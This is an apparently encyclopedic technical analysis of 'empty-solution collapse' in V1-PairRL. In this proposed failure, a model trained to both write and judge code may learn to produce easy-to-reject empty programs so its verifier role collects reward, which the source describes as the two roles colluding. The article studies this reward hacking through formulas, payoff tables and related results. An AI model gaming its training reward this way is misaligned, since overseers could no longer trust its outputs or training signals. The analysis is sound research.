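# Empty-solution collapse in the joint training of a generator and a pairwise verifier

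## How one model is trained to write solutions and to judge pairs of them

Empty-solution collapse is a proposed failure in training a single language model both to write solutions to problems, as the generator, and to judge whether solutions are correct, as the verifier. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) called it the "Empty Solution Loop" in *V1*. They propose that the generator drifts into writing empty or trivially wrong solutions because the verifier can easily reject these and earns reward for doing so. Their training method, V1-PairRL, includes a rule meant to prevent this. They have not published an experiment that isolates the loop, so much of the case for or against it depends on the details of the training.

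### Learning from answers that a program can check

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model produces several responses to a prompt, each response receives a numerical score, or reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In mathematics and programming, the score can come from automatically checking whether the final answer matches the known one or whether the code passes a set of tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

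V1-PairRL uses a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each problem the model writes a group of solutions, known as rollouts. Each rollout i receives a reward r_i, and the algorithm subtracts the average reward of the group:

A_i = r_i − mean(r)

The result, A_i, is the advantage of that rollout, which sets how strongly training reinforces or suppresses the response. If the model writes four programs for one problem and two of them pass every test, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5, and the advantages are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The update raises the probability of the tokens (the word fragments from which a model builds text) in the two passing programs and lowers it in the two failing ones. If only one program had passed, the mean would have been 0.25 and the advantages +0.75 for the success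 and −0.25 for each failure, so training reinforces a success more strongly when successes are rare. If all four programs fail or all four pass, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the generator learns nothing from that problem on that step.

Many versions of GRPO also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. V1-PairRL leaves out that division, so these are the advantages it would actually use. They enter the generation objective as follows:

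J_Gen = E[ (1 / Σ|o_i|) Σ_i Σ_t min(ρ_i,t · A_i, clip(ρ_i,t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i) ]

Here |o_i| is the length of rollout i in tokens, and ρ_i,t is the probability of the rollout's t-th token under the new parameters divided by its probability under the parameters that sampled it. Every token in a rollout carries the same advantage, whether or not its step was useful. Clipping limits how much a single batch can change the model. In V1-PairRL's settings, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage stops improving the objective once the token's ratio exceeds 1.28, and lowering the probability of a token with a negative advantage stops improving it once the ratio falls below 0.8. Many recipes also add a KL penalty for drifting away from the starting model. V1-PairRL sets this penalty to zero, so no term in the objective pulls the model back towards its original way of writing.

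### Why the model learns to judge as well

When a model writes 16 solutions to a hard problem, at least one is often correct, but the model has to pick which one to give the user. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a single attempt solves. Pass@N is the share for which at least one of N attempts is correct, which is the score that perfect selection would achieve. On the hard problems of LiveCodeBench v6, a benchmark of competitive programming tasks, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B had a Pass@1 of 40.2%. Singh and colleagues raised this to 63.9% without further training by having the same model compare its own 16 candidates and keeping the winner.

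Choosing among attempts takes less compute in mathematics, where final answers can be compared directly and a majority vote works fairly well. Two correct programs rarely look alike, so a vote can't be taken by counting matches. Running tests would show which program to choose, but there may be no tests outside a benchmark.

RL changes the kinds of mistakes a generator makes, so a separate verifier trained on the old mistakes may do badly at selecting among the new solutions. Joint training is meant to keep the two matched by training the verifier on what the generator currently writes. In *Putting the Value Back in RL*, Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025) had already trained one model as both reasoner and verifier, using the solutions that RL produces anyway. They reported that accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose by over 20% with parallel sampling. *Learning to Self-Verify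 Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) treats generation and self-verification as independent but complementary objectives, and reports gains in both abilities over training on generation alone.

Most earlier work on joint training used pointwise verification, in which the verifier sees one solution and scores it alone. V1-PairRL uses pairwise verification, in which the verifier sees two solutions to the same problem together and scores each, because pointwise scores tend to cluster near the maximum. On one programming problem, a pointwise verifier gave 12 of 16 candidates a perfect score of 10, although only four were correct, and it selected a brute-force program too slow for large inputs. On another problem, it gave the only correct candidate 8 and a wrong one 10. Pairwise comparison found a correct program on both problems.

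Singh and colleagues attribute the bunching of scores to the verifier having nothing to compare each program with, so that an 8 in one judgment need not mean the same as an 8 in the next. Seeing two programs together lets it apply the same standard to both. In their measurements, pairwise judging ranked a correct solution first 4.7 to 6.1 percentage points more often than pointwise judging. It also did better when both methods were given the same number of model calls. With 64 calls for writing and judging combined, a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family reached 45% on the programming benchmarks with pairwise verification and about 33% with pointwise. But comparison can also mislead the verifier. On a bug in Django, a web framework, the pairwise verifier preferred an elaborate patch spread over two files to a small one that fixed the problem, apparently because the larger patch looked more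 thorough beside it.

### One step of V1-PairRL

The training objective is the sum of a generation part and a verification part:

J = J_Gen + λ · J_PairVerif

The weight λ is 1.0, so neither part is scaled down. Both parts work on the same solutions.

In each step, the model first writes four solutions to a problem, each with reasoning followed by a program. The training code runs the programs against the problem's tests. A solution gets a generation reward of 1 if it is in the right format and its program passes every test, and 0 otherwise. An empty program therefore gets the same reward as a nearly correct one. The four rewards are then converted into four advantages, as in the example above.

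Next the training code pairs up the same four solutions, which gives six possible pairs. If two of the four solutions are correct, one pair has two correct members, four pairs have one, and one pair has none. The pair filter, the rule intended to block the empty-solution loop, keeps that last pair out of the verifier's training. For each pair the code uses, the model receives a fresh prompt with the problem, both programs, and instructions to trace each program through test cases, reason step by step, and finish by rating each program from 1 to 10. The model judges each pair once, and the budget allows four judgments per problem.

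The tests have already established which programs are correct, so the verifier's answer key comes free. Each solution has a true label y, which is 1 if it passed and 0 if it failed, and the verifier's rating, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is v. The reward for a judgment is

r_verif = ½ Σ I(|v − y| ≤ 0.2) · (1 − |v − y|)

where the sum runs over the two solutions in the pair. The symbol I stands for 1 when the condition in brackets holds and for 0 when it does not. This condition is the sparsity threshold: a score earns something only if it lies within 0.2 of the true label, so the verifier cannot collect reward by answering 0.5 to everything. Some invented scores show how the formula behaves on each kind of pair.

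| Pair | True labels | Verifier's scores | Credit for each score | r_verif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct | 1 and 1 | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.85 |
| One correct | 1 and 0 | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.9 and 0 | 0.45 |
| None correct | 0 and 0 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.90 |

In the middle row, the verifier ranks the two programs correctly but earns only half the reward, because its score of 0.3 for the wrong program misses the threshold. Scores of 0.7 and 0.3 would also have ranked the pair correctly but earned nothing. Although the verifier sees both solutions together, the reward depends on how each score compares with its own label. The formula doesn't require a pair to contain a better and a worse solution. The last row shows the reward it would give for a pair that the pair filter excludes.

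Singh and colleagues do not specify how they convert a rating from 1 to 10 into a number between 0 and 1, and the choice makes a small difference. If they divide by 10, a rating of 8 for a correct program becomes 0.8, which is just enough to earn credit. The lowest rating becomes 0.1, so the firmest rejection of an incorrect program earns only 0.9. A flawless judgment would then earn 1.0 on two correct solutions, 0.95 on a mixed pair and 0.9 on two incorrect ones. If they instead subtract 1 and divide by 9, a flawless judgment earns 1.0 on every kind of pair, but a rating of 8 for a correct program becomes 0.78 and earns nothing. Their procedure for choosing among solutions at test time divides differences between ratings by 9, which suggests, but does not confirm, that the training code uses the second conversion.

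Judgments also need advantages, but the model judges each pair only once, so there is no group of judgments on the same pair to average. V1-PairRL instead uses the mean verification reward across different prompts as the baseline, which makes this half of the training a form of REINFORCE, one of the oldest policy-gradient methods. If the mean reward were 0.60, the judgment in the table's first row would have an advantage of +0.25 and the one in the second row an advantage of −0.15. Because the baseline doesn't account for how hard a pair is to judge, easy pairs tend to produce positive advantages and hard pairs negative ones, regardless of how well the verifier did for a pair of that difficulty.

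The update then combines both objectives and changes the parameters that both roles share. With a batch of 64 problems, each update covers 256 solutions and up to 256 judgments.

### What the experiment found

Singh and colleagues tested the method on the Qwen model mentioned above, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has about four billion parameters. They trained it for 150 steps on the 24,000 coding problems from DeepCoder, an open recipe for training models to program with RL. If the batch size of 64 refers to problems, training used at most 9,600 of them, or 40% of the set.

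Every arm of the experiment had eight rollouts per problem. The baseline, ordinary RL, used all eight to write solutions. V1-PairRL, the joint method, used four for solutions and four for judgments, so it had half as many solutions to learn from. Training the baseline for longer with fewer rollouts per problem did not close its gap with V1-PairRL. Another arm, V1-PointRL, trained the same model jointly with a pointwise verifier under the same settings.

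This kind of training can easily go wrong for reasons unrelated to the verifier. The generation prompt includes an instruction not to put any thinking inside the code block. Without it, the model learned to fill its code with long comments, its responses hit the length limit, the rewards fell to zero and training collapsed.

The table gives V1-PairRL's lead, in percentage points, on two versions of LiveCodeBench and on CodeContests, another set of competition problems. Where a method had to choose among candidates, it chose from 16.

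| V1-PairRL compared with | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL, one attempt, no selection | 2.9 | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| Ordinary RL, both selecting by pairwise tournament | 3.6 | 1.9 | 8.9 |
| Joint training with a pointwise verifier, with selection | 6.5 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| Joint training on pairs generated offline, both selecting by pairwise tournament | 5.2 | 4.2 | 6.1 |

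The first row is the most relevant to collapse because it measures the generator alone. The model wrote better programs when it also learned to judge, at least with the pair filter and the sparsity threshold both in place. The paper suggests that practice in verification improves the model's reasoning in general, including the checking it does within its own chain of thought, but the experiment does not separate that explanation from others. The size of the gain also varies a good deal. Most of it comes from CodeContests, and the 2.7-point lead on the v6 evaluation set amounts to between three and four of its 131 problems.

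The tournament in the second and fourth rows is V1-Infer, the selection method that accompanies the training method. It compares each candidate with at least two others, uses the remaining comparisons on candidates with close scores, and then ranks all candidates by a win rate that gives lopsided verdicts more weight. Both models in each of those rows used it with two comparisons per candidate, so the difference between them comes from training.

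The third row is harder to interpret because the training and the selection method changed together: V1-PairRL selected by comparing pairs, and V1-PointRL by scoring candidates singly. Singh and colleagues attribute V1-PairRL's lead to the pairwise objective. V1-PairRL was also more accurate without selection, by about 6 points on CodeContests, which is better evidence for their view.

All of these comparisons use the pair filter, so they show that joint training can work with it, but not what would have happened without it.

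The reported gains have changed since the March 2026 preprint. Singh and colleagues' project page gives gains of 7 to 9% for V1-PairRL with selection over ordinary RL and pointwise joint training. That range fits the CodeContests results but not the LiveCodeBench results, where the leads over ordinary RL are 3.6 and 1.9 points. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version of *V1* gives a wider range of 3.8 to 10 points, which also covers mathematics and domains without checkable answers. The largest gain without selection is still 8.7 points. The conference version also tests V1-Infer on agents that work in a Linux terminal and on open-ended medical questions, and reports that most of the benefit remains when the judge is a smaller model than the writer. Training in domains without checkable answers raises a problem for the equations above, because the verifier's reward and the pair filter both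 depend on the correctness label y. The abstract does not specify how y is obtained when no test can supply it.

The comparison with offline data, in the table's last row, bears on whether the generator and verifier should learn together. Singh and colleagues had the untrained model write eight solutions to each problem before RL began. The verifier trained on these stored solutions throughout, while the generator went on changing. The model still practised both jobs, but it judged solutions written by an earlier version of itself, and it scored 4.2 to 6.1 points lower. Singh and colleagues conclude that the verifier has to train on the solutions the generator currently writes, which is a reasonable reading of a gap that appears on all three benchmarks.

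An empty-solution loop would need the generator to be able to make the verifier's next task easier. This can't happen with stored solutions, because the pairs are fixed before training starts. In V1-PairRL, the verifier judges the generator's latest output, so if the generator began to write worse programs, the verifier's task would change at once.

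## The authors' account: easy rejections are rewarded, so the generator supplies them

A verifier can earn the maximum reward on a pair that contains no correct program. In their March 2026 preprint, Singh and colleagues warn that if the verifier trains on such pairs, the generator "may collapse into producing empty or trivially incorrect outputs". In the slides for their ICML talk, they drop the "may" and write that the generator "degrades toward easy-to-reject garbage while the verifier farms reward".

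Both documents explain the loop in only a few sentences, so some steps in the argument below are inferred. When all four of the model's solutions to a hard problem fail, every label is 0, and without the pair filter, all six pairs can go to the verifier. Suppose the solutions are serious attempts and one is a plausible program with a mistake in a rare edge case. The verifier traces this program through a few inputs, misses the mistake and gives it a score of 0.8, which earns no reward. If the verifier gives the other program in the pair a 0, it receives a reward of 0.5 for the pair, half the maximum.

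Suppose the generator had instead written four empty programs. The verifier would have no code to trace, so it could give both programs in any pair 0 and receive the full reward of 1. If the mean verification reward in the batch is 0.60, this judgment has an advantage of +0.40, while the judgment that missed the edge case has an advantage of −0.10. The update therefore reinforces the judgment of the empty programs and suppresses the judgment of the serious attempts.

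In the authors' account, empty programs make the verifier's reward more certain, so training also comes to favour writing them, which supplies more pairs that are easy to reject. The preprint describes the generator and verifier as colluding, but neither would have to plan anything. They share parameters and the objective adds their rewards, so an update might raise the total by making solutions easier to judge. Whether V1-PairRL's update can do this depends on which tokens receive credit for the verifier's reward, and the authors assume that the credit assignment allows it.

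A model that reached the end of this process would have trouble leaving it. If nearly every solution is empty, the generation rewards are all 0 and so are their advantages. The verification rewards are all close to 1, and so close to the batch mean, which makes their advantages close to 0 too. V1-PairRL has no KL penalty, and it also sets the entropy bonus, a common extra term that rewards varied output, to zero. That leaves only the occasional lucky success to pull the model back towards writing programs.

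### Why the generation reward resists so little on hard problems

The generation reward should oppose this drift, since an empty program never passes the tests, but it does not favour a near miss over an empty program or a response in the wrong format. All three get a reward of 0, so they also get the same advantage within a group of solutions.

The reward for correct solutions favours trying over giving up, but only weakly on hard problems. If the model solves a problem with probability p, giving up lowers its expected reward by p. Successes are also rare. With p = 0.05, all four solutions fail 81% of the time, and with p = 0.01 they fail 96% of the time. Ordinary RL writes eight solutions per problem, and at p = 0.05 all eight fail only 66% of the time. Splitting the budget between writing and judging therefore leaves more groups of solutions from which the generator learns nothing. Without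 the pair filter, those groups would still train the verifier, and its reward would be the only part of the objective changing the model.

On easy problems, however, training penalises empty programs. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time, giving up lowers its expected reward by 0.9, and an empty program among three correct ones gets an advantage of −0.75. The model uses the same parameters for easy and hard problems, so a habit of writing nothing would soon be penalised unless it stayed confined to problems that the model can recognise as hard. The loop is therefore more plausible when the training problems are hard for the model throughout, or when the model can tell in advance which ones it will fail.

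### What a genuine attempt and an empty one would be worth

Singh and colleagues do not calculate when an empty program would get more reward than a real attempt. The calculation below does so using their objective. It assumes, in favour of their account, that the generator gets credit for the verifier's reward on each solution it writes.

Let a genuine attempt succeed with probability p, and let the verifier judge it correctly with probability a. Count a correct judgment as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and recall that λ is the weight on the verification part of the objective. The attempt is worth

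p + λa

An empty program never succeeds, but the verifier always judges it correctly, so it is worth λ. The empty program pays better when

p < λ(1 − a)

If λ = 1, as in V1-PairRL, and the verifier is right 80% of the time, this means any problem the model solves less than 20% of the time.

One solution gets the full weight λ, even though it accounts for only half of a pair's reward, because it appears in two judgments on average and the two halves add up to one. The four judgments on a problem each compare two solutions, which gives eight places for four solutions.

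| Chance of success, p | Verifier's accuracy, a | Weight, λ | Genuine attempt | Empty program | Pays better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.85 | 1.00 | Empty |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Neither |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.00 | Genuine |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | Empty |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 1 | 1.04 | 1.00 | Genuine |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.20 | Genuine |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 3 | 2.80 | 3.00 | Empty |

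The incentive to submit empty programs comes from the verifier's mistakes. If the verifier made none, a would be 1 and an empty program could never earn a higher reward than a real attempt, however hard the problem. A smaller λ also weakens the incentive, because it reduces what the generator can gain by making the verifier's task easier without changing the value of a correct program.

Under the assumption about credit used here, the sparsity threshold probably increases the incentive to generate empty programs, even though it is meant to prevent the other collapse that Singh and colleagues describe. The threshold denies credit to hesitant scores, which real programs receive far more often than empty ones do, so it lowers *a* for genuine attempts and leaves the reward for judging empty programs unchanged.

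For λ = 1 the condition can also be written as a < 1 − p. A verifier that rejected every solution to a problem would be right with probability 1 − p, the share of solutions that are wrong. So in V1-PairRL an empty program would get a higher reward only where the verifier is right less often than it would be if it rejected everything. In the table's first row, for example, the verifier is right 80% of the time, but rejecting every solution would make it right 95% of the time.

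A verifier this poor is plausible, because language models tend to be lenient when they judge their own solutions. On the programming problem where the pointwise verifier gave 12 of 16 candidates a perfect 10, at least eight of those 12 were wrong. The verifier was correct on at most half of the candidates, while rejecting all of them would have been correct on three quarters. At those rates, an empty program is worth 1 and a genuine attempt at most 0.75. But the authors chose that problem to show pointwise scoring at its worst, and V1-PairRL judges solutions in pairs.

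Training the verifier doesn't necessarily remove the problem either, because a verifier can do well on average and badly on hard problems. Suppose 60% of the training problems are easy, with p = 0.9, and 40% are hard, with p = 0.1, so that 58% of solutions are correct overall. A verifier that can't distinguish easy problems from hard ones, or good programs from bad ones, does best by accepting everything that looks like a program. On the hard problems it is then right only 10% of the time, so a genuine attempt is worth 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. An empty program, which even this verifier can recognise, is worth 1. These numbers are invented, but the authors' account would be most convincing under the conditions they describe.

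### A verifier that knows only the success rate

Consider next a verifier that knows how often the model solves a given problem but can't tell which of the solutions are correct. It has to give every solution to that problem the same score, v. A score of 0.8 or more earns v when the solution is correct, so its expected reward is pv. A score of 0.2 or less earns 1 − v when the solution is wrong, so its expected reward is (1 − p)(1 − v). Scores in between earn nothing. The best choice is 1 if most solutions are correct and 0 if most are wrong, and the expected reward is

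max(p, 1 − p)

Adding the generator's own reward gives a total of p + λ · max(p, 1 − p). Like the payoff comparison, this total is derived from the published formula and relies on the same assumption about credit.

| Chance of success, p | Verifier's best expected reward | Total, λ = 0.5 | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.90 |
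| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.13 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

In the λ = 1 column, the total stays at 1 until p reaches one half. A generator that improves from never solving a problem to solving it a quarter of the time gains 0.25 from the tests, but its solutions also become less predictable, and the verifier loses 0.25. The model therefore has no incentive to improve on the problems where it has most to learn. With λ = 2, every improvement up to p = one half lowers the total. With λ = 0.5, improvement always raises the total, though on hard problems it does so by half as much as it would without a verifier.

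The total is exactly constant over the flat stretch only if the lowest rating counts as 0. If the training code divides ratings by 10, rejecting a wrong program earns at most 0.9. The total for λ = 1 is then 0.9 + 0.1p for p below about 0.47, so improvement still raises the total, but at a tenth of the usual rate.

Solving the problem every time gives the highest total in every column. A model can get stuck writing empty solutions while it solves a problem less than half the time, but past that point the reward favors further improvement. Even in the flat stretch, genuine attempts earn more than empty programs if the verifier can partly tell good programs from bad ones. If p is 0.3, rejecting every program is right 70% of the time. A somewhat discriminating verifier might be right 85% of the time, and a genuine attempt would then be worth 0.3 + 0.85 = 1.15, against 1 for an empty program.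 Verifier training aims at this improvement, so at λ = 1 the incentive to write empty programs should be greatest early in training and fade as the verifier learns.

Near-blanket rejection may already have caused trouble in a real system. *RL Tango* (2025) jointly trains a generator and a verifier that comments on individual steps of a solution. Early in training the generator's solutions are mostly wrong, so most of the verifier's labels are negative, and with the ordinary GRPO advantage the verifier collapses. A verifier that can earn 1 − p by rejecting everything would probably fail this way when p is small. To prevent the collapse, *RL Tango* weights correct and incorrect solutions in inverse proportion to the square root of their numbers. In a batch of 10 correct and 90 incorrect solutions, each correct one would count three times as much as each incorrect one, reducing the imbalance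 between the two groups from 9:1 to 3:1.

That collapse began in the verifier and harmed the generator by giving it poor feedback on its steps. The paper does not describe a generator that learned to write solutions that were easy to reject. It supports the claim that a verifier will end up rejecting everything when most solutions are wrong, but V1's explanation also requires the generator to then adapt to the verifier.

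### What has been observed

A direct test would train the same model twice, once with the pair filter and once without it, and count the empty programs. Neither the preprint nor the slides report such a comparison. They contain no training curve for a run that allows incorrect–incorrect pairs and no figure for how often the generator writes an empty program in any run. Singh and colleagues do not mention the loop in the ICML abstract or the lay summary published with it. Their project page describes the joint training and the comparison with offline data, but not the loop or the pair filter. The full conference paper, its reviews or the code repository could still contain such a test.

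In the slides, Singh and colleagues call both the sparsity threshold and the pair filter necessary. They say that removing the threshold makes the model's solutions collapse, but they give no corresponding result for removing the filter. The preprint's appendix likewise reports that, "in practice", leaving out the threshold led to a collapse in the quality of the solutions. This is an observation from training, though it concerns V1-PointRL, the version with a pointwise verifier, and comes without a curve or a number. For the pair filter, the preprint gives only the argument about easy rejections.

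The authors also say that a verifier trained without the threshold gives every solution about 0.5, to avoid ever being very wrong. But without the threshold, a score of v earns v on a correct solution and 1 − v on a wrong one. A score of 0.5 therefore always earns 0.5, while the better of 0 and 1 earns max(p, 1 − p) on average, where p is the probability that the solution is correct. That is never less than 0.5, so a verifier that maximises its expected reward gains nothing by scoring everything 0.5. The collapse may well have happened as the authors report it, but the incentive they describe does not follow from their formula. Similarly, if they did see empty solutions when they trained without the pair filter, they would still need separate evidence for their explanation.

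V1-PointRL may come closest to a test of the loop. Its verifier judges one solution at a time, so a rule about pairs cannot apply to it as written, and it earns the full reward of 1 for giving an empty program a score of 0. The incentive that the authors worry about should therefore be present, yet V1-PointRL's generator did not collapse in the reported results. V1-PairRL's leads over the two other methods on CodeContests imply that V1-PointRL's Pass@1 was nearly 3 points higher than ordinary RL's.

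Two details weaken this evidence. The authors do not say whether the pointwise verifier also skipped problems with no correct solution, which would have had much the same effect as the pair filter. They also chose which checkpoint of each model to evaluate by its validation accuracy, so a model that improved for 100 steps and then collapsed would still have produced a good checkpoint.

Empty programs can also appear for a reason unrelated to the verifier. A response gives its reasoning before its program, so a response that reaches the 24,576-token limit while still reasoning contains no program. The preprint reports that training made the models' reasoning longer and that responses often hit the limit at test time, especially those of the ordinary RL model. If this also happened often enough during training without the pair filter, it would look much like the loop. Generation rewards would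 fall, the verifier would receive empty programs, and its rewards would rise because empty programs are easy to reject. Seeing these three changes together wouldn't establish that the verifier's reward had caused generation rewards to fall.

A result from another group is also hard to reconcile with the loop. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* reports that rewarding a model only for self-verification produced a generator about as good as one given standard generation training, with better reasoning traces. With no generation reward, p drops out of the reward comparison, so a genuine attempt is worth a and an empty one is worth 1. If the generator received credit for the verifier's reward, it should have drifted towards empty answers on every problem where the verifier was fallible, but it learned to solve problems. How much this counts against Singh and colleagues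 depends on how closely that training resembled theirs, especially on whether the verifier trained on large numbers of the generator's current wrong answers.

Sharing parameters can nevertheless lead to a severe collapse. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), which uses the verifier's scores as the generator's reward, shows one in a training curve. When one set of parameters did both jobs without safeguards, performance on IFEval, a benchmark that uses a program to check whether instructions were followed, fell by roughly 19 points over 400 steps and ended well below where the model had started. The verifier had come to score answers too highly. The measured reward could rise because the model wrote better answers or because it scored the same answers higher, and the shared objective did not distinguish between the two.

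The verifier in *Soft-SVeRL* drifted towards accepting everything, which is the opposite of the failure Singh and colleagues describe. V1-PairRL's verifier cannot gain by doing this, because its labels come from the tests and it gets no reward for accepting a wrong program. The generator's reward in *Soft-SVeRL* also depended on the verifier's scores, so faults in those scores affected it directly. In V1-PairRL, the generator's reward comes from the tests, not from the verifier's scores.

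## Whether the verifier's reward can change what the generator writes

Singh and colleagues' explanation of the collapse requires a credit path, meaning that the reward for a judgment also reinforces the tokens of the solution being judged. The payoff comparison above assumed that such a path exists. But the published equations are also compatible with a narrower reading, in which test results alone determine which solution tokens training reinforces, and solutions are only input text when the model learns to judge them. On this reading, it is hard to see how a reward for judging could lead the model to write empty programs. Singh and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, which comes from working out which tokens each reward can reinforce.

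### Two ways to raise the verifier's reward

Let s stand for the solutions that the model writes to a problem x, j for its judgment of them, and r(j, s) for the reward that the judgment earns. The expected verification reward is

R(θ) = Σ_s π_θ(s | x) · Σ_j π_θ(j | x, s) · r(j, s)

where π_θ(s | x) is the probability that a model with parameters θ writes s, and π_θ(j | x, s) is the probability that it then gives judgment j. The parameters appear twice because the same model does both jobs. The gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises R fastest, therefore has two terms:

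∇R = E[ r · ∇ log π_θ(j | x, s) ] + E[ r · ∇ log π_θ(s | x) ]

The judgment term makes high-reward judgments more likely and treats the solutions as fixed. The sampling term makes the model more likely to write solutions that lead to high-reward judgments, so it is a credit path.

Suppose the generator writes an empty program with probability q and makes a serious attempt otherwise. The verifier always judges empty programs correctly and judges serious attempts correctly with probability a. If a correct judgment earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, then

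R = q + (1 − q)a

When 10% of programs are empty (q = 0.10) and the verifier judges 80% of serious attempts correctly (a = 0.80), its reward R is 0.82. If the verifier improves until it judges 90% of serious attempts correctly, R rises to 0.91. R also rises to 0.91 if the verifier stays the same and the share of empty programs rises to 55%. The judgment term pushes training towards a more accurate verifier, and the sampling term pushes it towards more empty programs.

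The generator's own reward is (1 − q)p, where p is the chance that a serious attempt passes the tests. Adding λR, the weighted verification reward, and differentiating with respect to q gives

λ(1 − a) − p

This is positive when p < λ(1 − a), the condition from the payoff comparison. Without the sampling term, only −p remains, which is never positive, so the rewards never favour an empty program, however poor the verifier is. On problems that the model cannot solve at all, p is 0 and the rewards neither favour nor discourage an empty program.

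### Which term V1-PairRL computes

Singh and colleagues write out the generation objective in full but describe the verification objective only in words. In a verification rollout, the prompt contains the two programs, and the response contains only the verifier's reasoning and ratings.

The generation objective sums over response tokens, and each token contributes through its probability ratio ρ. If the verification objective has the same form, only the judgment tokens have such ratios, not the programs in the prompt. The pairs come from the old parameters, which stay fixed while the training code calculates the update, so the gradient contains only the judgment term.

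To include the sampling term, the code would have to go back to the original solution rollouts and add part of the verification reward to their advantages. The preprint doesn't describe such a step, and it bases these advantages on the test results.

Ordinary RL software would omit the sampling term by default. Singh and colleagues trained their models with two open libraries, rLLM and verl. Libraries of this kind normally calculate the loss on response tokens only, so they treat solutions in a verification prompt like any other input. Checking the project's public code could settle whether the generator receives credit for the verification reward, because that reward would then be included in the advantages of the solution rollouts.

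The preprint's explanation that the generator "degrades to maximize the verifier's ease of judgment" makes more sense as a description of the full objective. If J_PairVerif is an expectation over solutions that the current model writes, its value rises when those solutions become easier to judge, so the generator could raise it by degrading in this way. But an update that omits the sampling term does not follow the full gradient of that objective.

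The earlier arithmetic shows when empty programs would raise the total reward, but training gives the generator an incentive to write them only if the update passes some of that reward on to the solution tokens. Similarly, an examiner who is paid for every correct mark would earn more if the candidates handed in blank papers, but the candidates have no reason to do so unless they receive some of the money.

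Selection could push the generator toward empty programs even if training never credits it with the verifier's reward. Researchers who ran many versions and kept the one with the highest combined reward might keep one that wrote empty programs. Singh and colleagues instead chose checkpoints by accuracy on validation problems, which works against empty programs.

### How learning to judge can change writing

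Even without a credit path, judging can affect writing because both use the same parameters. Suppose an update moves the parameters a small distance η in the direction g_J, the gradient for the judgment tokens. The log-probability that the model writes a solution s then changes by approximately

η · g_J · ∇ log π_θ(s | x)

The last product measures how much the change that improves judging also makes s more likely. It can be positive or negative, depending on how the network represents the two tasks. Nothing in the formula makes it positive for solutions that are easy to judge. Any effect on writing is therefore a side effect that could help or harm the generator.

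The published evidence mostly shows that the verifier's reward helps the generator. Singh and colleagues attribute V1-PairRL's better single-attempt results to a general improvement in reasoning, which would be an effect of this kind. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* also supports this, finding that a model can learn to solve problems from verification rewards alone.

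The same paper also describes earlier work with a less favourable result. Researchers used imitation and fixed templates to train models to judge whether other models' outputs were correct. This training could shorten the models' own responses, sometimes with slightly worse performance. Because the judged outputs came from other models, there was no credit path to the model's own solutions. The reported effect is mild, and the responses were shorter rather than empty, but it shows that training a model to judge can change how much it writes.

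A stronger version of this effect might produce something like empty solutions. V1's coding and judging prompts present the problem under the same heading, but a judgment ends in ratings and needs no program. A model that spent much of its training on easy rejections might start answering coding problems briefly too, or answer them with a review. Either response would fail the tests. This mechanism is a conjecture, and Singh and colleagues do not report seeing it.

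The tests would often fail to correct such a drift, because they give no gradient when every solution to a problem fails. In a batch of 64 hard problems with p = 0.05, only about 12 problems would have at least one correct solution on average. Without the pair filter, the batch could train the model on 256 judgments, while the tests would give a gradient for only the 48 or so solutions to those 12 problems.

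V1-PairRL uses no KL penalty or entropy bonus. Either would act even on groups where every solution fails, because neither depends on the test results. Drift on hard problems can therefore continue until it starts to lower success on problems the model sometimes solves.

### A state that training cannot leave

A model that writes only empty programs and rejects them all gets almost no gradient. If every judgment also gets exactly the same reward, all advantages are zero and the parameters stop changing.

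Zero advantages could keep a collapse going, but they don't explain why one would begin. A model that solved every problem and judged every pair perfectly would also have zero advantages everywhere. Training stops in both cases because the rewards no longer vary, and a zero gradient does not show that training was heading toward either one.

The two readings do differ about what happens near the empty state. Suppose the model still makes an occasional serious attempt, and one passes the tests while the other three solutions in its group are empty. The successful solution has an advantage of +0.75 and each empty one has −0.25. On the narrower reading, only these advantages affect the solution tokens, so training pushes the model away from the empty state. If there is a credit path, serious attempts also lose reward whenever the verifier misjudges them. Where p < λ(1 − a), that loss is larger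 than the gain from occasional successes, and training pushes the model back towards writing nothing.

Even on the narrower reading, escape could take a long time. V1-PairRL generates 256 solutions per step. If 1% of them are serious attempts and 5% of those succeed, the model produces one success about every eight steps, or about 19 in a run of 150 steps. If only 0.1% are serious attempts, it produces about two in the run. A model stuck this way would look as though training had pushed it there, even if it got there through a side effect. The run with comment-filled programs, described earlier, also reached zero reward although nothing rewarded failure.

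### What happened without the sparsity threshold

Singh and colleagues report that V1-PointRL collapsed after they removed the sparsity threshold. Its solutions got worse even though the threshold applies only to the reward for judgments. This is the most direct evidence from their own training that the verifier's reward can harm what the generator writes.

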